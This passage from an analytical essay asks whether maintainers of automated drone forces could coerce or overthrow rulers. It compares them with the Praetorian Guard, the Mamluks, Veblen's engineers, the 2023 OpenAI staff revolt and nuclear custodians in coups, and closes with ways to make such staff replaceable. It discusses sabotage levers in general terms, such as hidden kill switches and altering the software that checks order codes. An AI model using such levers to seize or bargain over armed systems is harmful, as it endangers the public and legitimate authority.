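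Rome's Praetorian guardsmen came to expect a payment from every new emperor. In AD 68 one of their commanders promised them 7,500 denarii each to support Galba, who then refused to pay, saying that he recruited his soldiers and did not buy them. A rival, Otho, bribed 23 guardsmen to proclaim him emperor in January 69, and soldiers killed Galba the same day.

In 193 the emperor Pertinax paid the men of the Praetorian Guard 3,000 denarii each. Three months later a group of guardsmen killed him because he would not pay more, and the Guard auctioned the throne. The winner, a rich senator named Didius Julianus, promised more than 6,000 denarii a man and reigned for about two months. The armies on the Danube preferred Septimius Severus, the governor of a frontier province, who marched on Rome. He lured the guardsmen out of their camp unarmed, dismissed them, and replaced them with men from his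 own legions.

In both 41 and 193, the Guard had the decisive force near the ruler, and its men lived together and could act together. The outcomes differed because most of the empire outside Rome accepted Claudius, who belonged to the ruling family, whereas Julianus had only money. Severus also had thousands of soldiers who could replace the guardsmen immediately. To make an emperor and profit from it, the Guard needed decisive force near the ruler, no quick replacement, an ability to act together, a successor others would accept, and a good chance of surviving under him.

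Later guardsmen made the same mistake in 306. When one of the empire's rulers tried to disband them, they proclaimed their own emperor, Maxentius. Constantine defeated him in 312, abolished the Praetorian Guard, sent its remaining men to distant parts of the empire and pulled down their camp.

The Mamluks of Egypt went further and took the throne themselves. Rulers bought them as enslaved boys, mostly from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a large regiment of them. He died in 1249 during a French crusade against Egypt, which the regiment did much to defeat. His son Turanshah began giving the best posts to his own followers, and in May 1250 officers of the regiment murdered him. They recognised the old sultan's widow, Shajar al-Durr, as ruler, and within three months a Mamluk commander named Aybak had married her and become sultan.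 Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

| What the guards needed | Praetorians, 41 | Praetorians, 193 | Mamluks, 1250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive force near the ruler | Yes | Yes, until the legions came | Yes, with the best cavalry in Egypt |
| No quick replacement | Yes, as no general marched on Rome | No | Yes, and they later trained their own recruits |
| Ability to act together | One camp | One camp | One regiment |
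| A successor others accept | The dead emperor's uncle | A senator the legions rejected | The sultan's widow, then a commander |
| Survival afterwards | Yes | No, Severus dismissed them | Yes, for 267 years |

### Maintainers in the guards' place

Maintainers would have decisive force if the machines they controlled could defeat every other armed group. They would not need to be near the palace, because they could update the robots guarding it from anywhere. But they would be unarmed themselves, and if the ruler still had one loyal battalion of human soldiers, it could take their office building in an hour unless the drones defended the building. To threaten him, the staff would have to take control of the drones before he knew of any dispute.

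Maintainers' greatest advantage over palace guards is that they are harder to replace. Severus could fill the Praetorian Guard quickly because his legionaries were already trained soldiers. Few armies have a second set of people who know how their submarines' software works. However, a ruler needs his guards every night, while drones may keep flying for weeks after the last engineer leaves, just as San Francisco's network kept running while Terry Childs was in jail. Engineers who stop work give the ruler time to find replacements. To hurt him immediately, they would have to sabotage something, and he could imprison them for that.

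About 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981, believing that air travel could not continue without them. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept flights running on a reduced schedule, and the government spent years training new controllers.

A strike also needs nearly every technician to take part. If a ruler could run his force for a few months with 30 of his 300 maintainers, at least 271 would have to stay out, and he could offer strikers a fortune to come back. One saboteur might be enough to ground the fleet, but acting alone, he could hardly bargain for anyone else.

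The Praetorian Guard made Claudius emperor, but engineers would have trouble finding someone they could install. Judges, tax officials, banks, foreign governments and any remaining human troops would have to accept the new ruler, so the engineers would need a vice-president, a general or a chief executive who already had some claim to rule. That person would then lead the plot and would need the engineers only for a while.

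Engineers who helped a new ruler take power would not be certain to survive under him. Claudius became emperor because Caligula was murdered, yet he had the leading assassin executed. A new ruler would know what the engineers could do to him and would want to replace them. Unlike guardsmen, they could protect themselves by hiding a switch that grounded the fleet if they lost their access. Davis Lu hid a similar switch in his company's systems. But the switch would deter the ruler only if he knew about it, and he would then try hard to have it found.

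### What it takes to rule

A technician who can ground a fleet of drones can veto anything the ruler wants to do with it, but he can't use the grounded fleet to collect a tax or arrest a minister. He can only bargain, by offering to let the drones fly if the ruler gives him what he wants.

Suppose, for illustration, that each day without the fleet costs the ruler $5 million and that outsiders would need 60 days to get it working again. If he thinks only about this quarrel, he will pay his 300 maintainers up to $300 million, or $1 million each. If outsiders needed ten days, he would pay at most $50 million. The staff's price therefore depends on how long he would be without a fleet if he refused. During an uprising, a single day without it might end his rule, so he would agree to almost any sum, though he could break the promise later.

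Someone who could redirect the fleet would be closer to ruling, but he would still need people to obey him wherever there were no drones. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen saw that technicians could stop industry but would find it difficult to run afterwards.

In Veblen's account, the rulers were the owners and bankers who controlled American industry without understanding it. He described industry as a set of interdependent processes that only engineers knew how to keep running. The owners distrusted the engineers but couldn't do without them. He thought industrial workers were too numerous and too divided to challenge the owners, while engineers were few and had similar training and outlooks. A general strike of technical specialists would involve only "a minute fraction of one per cent" of the population, but he thought it would quickly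 bring down the old order.

His argument fits an automated force better than it fitted the economy of 1921. He admitted that industry could run tolerably well through a good deal of disruption, because its parts did not yet depend on one another closely enough for a breakdown to be fatal. A drone fleet that takes all its updates from one source may not be able to keep running through similar disruption.

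But Veblen also gave reasons to doubt that engineers would use this power. In the book's last chapter, he called them "fairly contented subalterns" who worked separately under their employers' orders. Americans admired businessmen and regarded technicians as cranks who needed supervision, and most technicians more or less agreed. He wrote that there was no reason to fear or hope for a revolution. Many readers have nevertheless taken the book as a serious prediction, but American engineers have never staged the strike he described.

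Even if they had, he thought they could not have run the country by themselves. Technicians alone could halt industry within a few weeks. But without the public's consent and the active support of skilled workers in transport and the main industries, they would be "substantially helpless" to set up anything in its place, and would achieve only a short period of hardship and quarrelling. He wanted them first to spend a long time explaining their plans to the public and winning over the workers.

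Veblen thought engineers lacked the support of skilled workers and the consent of the public. Full automation would make up for the first, because machines would do the work of many of those workers, but it would not give engineers the public's consent. A staff that controlled every security robot might try to govern by fear instead, but few engineers have shown any wish to do so, and the staff would have to agree on who gave the orders.

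### Weber's indispensable slaves

The German sociologist Max Weber argued, in the chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, that being indispensable does not determine how much power a group has. Modern states could no longer do without their millions of officials, but if being indispensable were decisive, he wrote, slaves ought to have held power wherever an economy depended on their labour.

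A plantation owner needed slaves but could replace any one of them. He kept them unarmed, and he could call on other owners and the state if they rebelled. Mamluks also began as slaves, but they ruled Egypt for more than 250 years because they had horses, weapons, officers and barracks. Weber's remark holds for plantation slaves, but the Mamluks show that indispensable people can take power if they are armed and organised. Individual maintainers are harder to replace than field slaves were, but they are unarmed unless they can use the drones against someone.

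Weber thought experts were powerful, and he compared a ruler facing his trained officials to a "dilettante facing the expert". Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. His officials did not intend to take his throne, but they blocked the policy by ignoring the decrees, which they regarded as the passing ideas of an amateur.

Weber thought a monarch was best protected by a crowd of people hoping for promotion, who could replace any official who became inconvenient. Officials without private wealth depended on the monarch most, because they could least afford to lose their posts. On this reasoning, an engineer with a standing offer from a company resembles the rich officials whose wealth let them defy a king. Rulers also set up committees in which experts checked one another, which Weber considered a way to use experts' knowledge without being ruled by them.

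He also noticed that officials will usually work for whoever controls the organisation. Otto von Bismarck, Germany's long-serving chancellor, had made his fellow ministers completely dependent on him, and was surprised when they calmly carried on after he resigned. A staff like that would be unlikely to choose a ruler, but it would also do little to protect the one it had.

### Five days at OpenAI

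In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff brought back a chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board that legally controlled the company had dismissed. The board removed him on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. By the following week more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. One signer, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was a director who had helped dismiss him. Late on Tuesday 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

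The episode partly resembles Claudius's accession. A body with legal authority made a decision, but the people it depended on disagreed and had a candidate of their own. The company's rules allowed the board to dismiss its chief executive, so the staff put loyalty to the ruler above something like loyalty to the constitution. They may have had good reasons, since the board said little about what Altman had done and many employees feared that the company would collapse.

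They also had a financial reason. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman, and offered jobs at matching pay to employees who followed him. It already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied OpenAI's computers, so a departing team might have resumed its work quickly.

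The job offers made the threat believable, and the shares gave nearly everyone a financial interest in its success. Nobody can tell how many would have signed out of loyalty to Altman alone, because they had both loyalty and money as reasons to sign. Some employees later told reporters that they had never much wanted to work for Microsoft and had signed to put pressure on the board. The directors gave in before anyone had to leave.

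A state is much better placed to withstand a staff revolt than OpenAI's board was. Most of the company's value was in what its employees knew, which they could take with them, whereas military engineers who resign leave the drones, barracks and keys behind. Microsoft could lawfully offer jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, but a foreign government that did this for a country's drone maintainers would be recruiting traitors. OpenAI's directors had no police, and 700 people could sign the letter openly because it was legal. A state that loses its drone engineers still has tax revenue, courts and perhaps some soldiers, while a software company that loses nearly all its staff has little left.

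OpenAI's employees only threatened to leave. Military maintainers could also disable the systems they left behind, which would frighten a ruler far more and put the maintainers at far greater risk.

The staff got their leader back and were able to sell their shares, but the victory gave them no permanent power, such as a seat on the board or a right to choose the next chief executive. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and Sutskever left the company two months later.

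### The people who looked after nuclear weapons

The people who guard, maintain and operate nuclear weapons are already a small, vetted staff with extreme leverage, and some have had to choose sides during a coup. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of such moments. Of the nine countries it counts as having built nuclear weapons, four (France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union, later Russia) had political crises that affected control of the weapons.

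On 22 April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. At a base in the Sahara, General Jean Thiry was preparing France's fourth nuclear test. Paris ordered him to carry out the test as soon as possible. Maurice Challe, one of the rebel generals and a fellow air force officer, telephoned and asked him to keep "your little bomb" for them. Thiry replied, "Yes, yes, we'll see," according to a physicist who helped lead the bomb programme.

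Thiry was in the position of an undecided colonel in Singh's account of coups, and he seems to have waited about a day to see who would win. The commander of French forces in the Sahara had sided with the rebels, and some soldiers at the base sympathised with them. The civilian scientists urged Thiry to fire the device. One of them drove its core to the test tower in his Citroën while a heavily guarded convoy left empty as a decoy. Thiry's men detonated the device in a sandstorm at dawn on 25 April, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up. It yielded roughly one kiloton instead of the expected six to 18.

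Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was. A common account is that France fired the device to keep it from the rebels, but Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, concluded that this never happened. Tertrais, who wrote the study of Algeria, thinks de Gaulle moved the test forward mainly to show that he was in charge, and that fear of capture influenced Thiry's timing. He also thinks the device was probably never at real risk. The rebels had no plan to seize it and could not have used it as a weapon, though they could have announced that they had the bomb.

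In Moscow in August 1991, the leaders of the coup against Gorbachev at one point held all three of the briefcases for authorising a nuclear launch. The heads of the three strategic services cut them off from the nuclear command system. The commander of the land-based missiles also visibly lowered their alert level, allegedly to reassure Washington. Another account says he recalled the missiles to their bases so that he could supervise the crews. These men denied the plotters nuclear weapons, but they did not choose who governed next, because Yeltsin's side won that contest in the streets and barracks.

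When Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his security chief, Alexander Korzhakov, illegally took the nuclear briefcase and reportedly declared, "Whoever has the button has the power." Yeltsin dismissed him the next summer, and Korzhakov had to leave the Kremlin like any other former employee.

Governments have worked to make sure that custodians can't use what they guard. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem one of "always" and "never". A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise, but measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons, distinguishes between assertive control, where civilian leaders keep the means of use out of officers' hands, and delegative control, where they rely on officers' judgement.

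In 1960 a US congressional committee found that the only thing protecting some American nuclear weapons in Europe was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The finding led the United States to install coded locks on weapons. A custodian without the code can hide or break the weapon but can't fire it. A designer could try the same with drones by keeping the codes for giving orders away from the maintainers. But the maintainers also update the software that checks those codes, so they could change it to accept orders without them.

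The nuclear record applies only partly to an automated force. Nuclear custodians in a coup seem to hesitate, look for the likely winner, and keep the weapon away from a side they distrust. But they have had little temptation to do more, because a nuclear device can't clear a street or guard a ministry, whereas security robots can. Drones also need frequent updates, while nuclear weapons may sit untouched for long periods, so drone maintainers would have many more opportunities to intervene. In Algeria and Moscow, senior officers made the main decisions, and they had troops, reputations and friends among the rivals for power.

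There are also only a few cases, and Sokolski warns that it may now be in the interest of people who lived through them to embellish or lie about what they intended. The cases don't show that every group of custodians will hold together either. China's nuclear research centre split between two factions in 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, and a quarrelling drone staff might be harder to bargain with than a united one.

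### What the staff would probably ask for

Engineers are more likely to gain high pay and a say over policy than to stage a coup. Even the Praetorians spent much of their history collecting money from emperors they had not chosen, who paid rather than risk the guard's disloyalty. When Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus took the throne together in 161, they had no rival in sight, yet they paid each guardsman 5,000 denarii, more than Claudius had.

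The Guard could also overrule an emperor and leave him in office. After conspirators murdered the emperor Domitian in 96, the guardsmen demanded the execution of one of their own commanders for his part in it, and the new emperor, Nerva, had to give in. This showed that he could not protect the people who had helped him to the throne.

Maintainers could veto decisions more quietly. Suppose a minister wants to buy half his drones from another company. The staff tell him that making the two systems work together will take four years and that the fleet will be vulnerable until then. They may be right, or they may be protecting their jobs, and he has nobody else to ask. They could block outside auditors or a new AI system in the same way, without making a threat, much as Frederick's officials obstructed his decrees.

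A staff that tells a president it can't safely remove the safeguard against firing on demonstrators may save lives, whether or not that is true. The same staff could use the same excuse to keep a corrupt contract. Citizens would have trouble telling the two cases apart because only the staff could explain the difference.

An engineers' coup would be most likely if all the machines ran on one platform, few human troops remained, and a politician with some claim to office wanted help. Even then, the politician would probably end up ruling, and the engineers would only be rewarded with money. A staff that also controlled the training of its successors, as the Mamluks did, would have a better chance of keeping power for itself.

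### Making the staff replaceable

A ruler can reduce what the staff can demand by shortening the time he would need to replace them. The methods are well known, but each costs money or weakens security.

A duplicate team could take over during a strike. If it had 150 engineers paid $150,000 a year each, it would cost the ruler $22.5 million a year. In the earlier example, this might cut the time needed to restore the fleet from 60 days to ten, and the most he would pay the strikers from $300 million to $50 million. The team would be worth its cost if he otherwise expected at least one such strike every 11 years. But if the standby engineers had full access, the number of people who could misuse it would rise from 300 to 450. If one person in a thousand is disloyal, the chance of having at least one disloyal person with access would rise from 26 to 36 per cent. The ruler could have the standby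 team practise on a copy of the system and withhold the real keys until an emergency, but then they would have no experience of running the real system when they had to take over.

Rotating engineers between systems would stop any one person from being the only expert on a system. If engineers moved every three years and needed six months to learn each new job, they would spend a sixth of their working time learning. The ruler would need 360 engineers to do the work of 300, at an extra cost of $9 million a year. After a few moves, every system would have former maintainers who could return to it in an emergency but would also know how to attack it.

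Good documentation is a cheaper way to make engineers replaceable, but those who write it lose bargaining power with every page. A ruler should expect them to leave things out, whether on purpose or because they are busy. He could test the manual by giving it to engineers who have never seen the system and asking them to send a harmless update to a test drone. Foreign intelligence services would also pay more for a better manual.

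Buying from rival suppliers, discussed earlier as a way to limit what a saboteur could reach, would also limit what a striking staff could demand, though separate fleets would cost more and work together less well. Roman emperors kept troops outside the Praetorian Guard for a similar reason. Tiberius used soldiers Sejanus did not command to kill him, and Diocletian later sidelined the Guard by living in Asia Minor with two new corps as his bodyguards. But a staff that can ground only half the fleet can still cause a crisis, and suppliers may merge or hire one another's engineers.

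All these measures are easier to introduce before the staff are indispensable. Engineers who learn that the ruler is training their replacements have a reason to act before their veto weakens, as the Praetorians did in 306. Guardsmen whom the emperor Vitellius had dismissed in 69 joined his rival Vespasian and helped to defeat him. A government that starts late could promise the existing staff pensions or other posts, which would cost more but might make them less likely to fight.

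A president who commanded the standby team could also use it to replace maintainers who refused an unlawful order. To prevent this, a legislature could require a court's approval before the standby team receives its keys. The president could still end a strike over pay by showing the court that pay was the reason for it, but he might be without drones until the court ruled.
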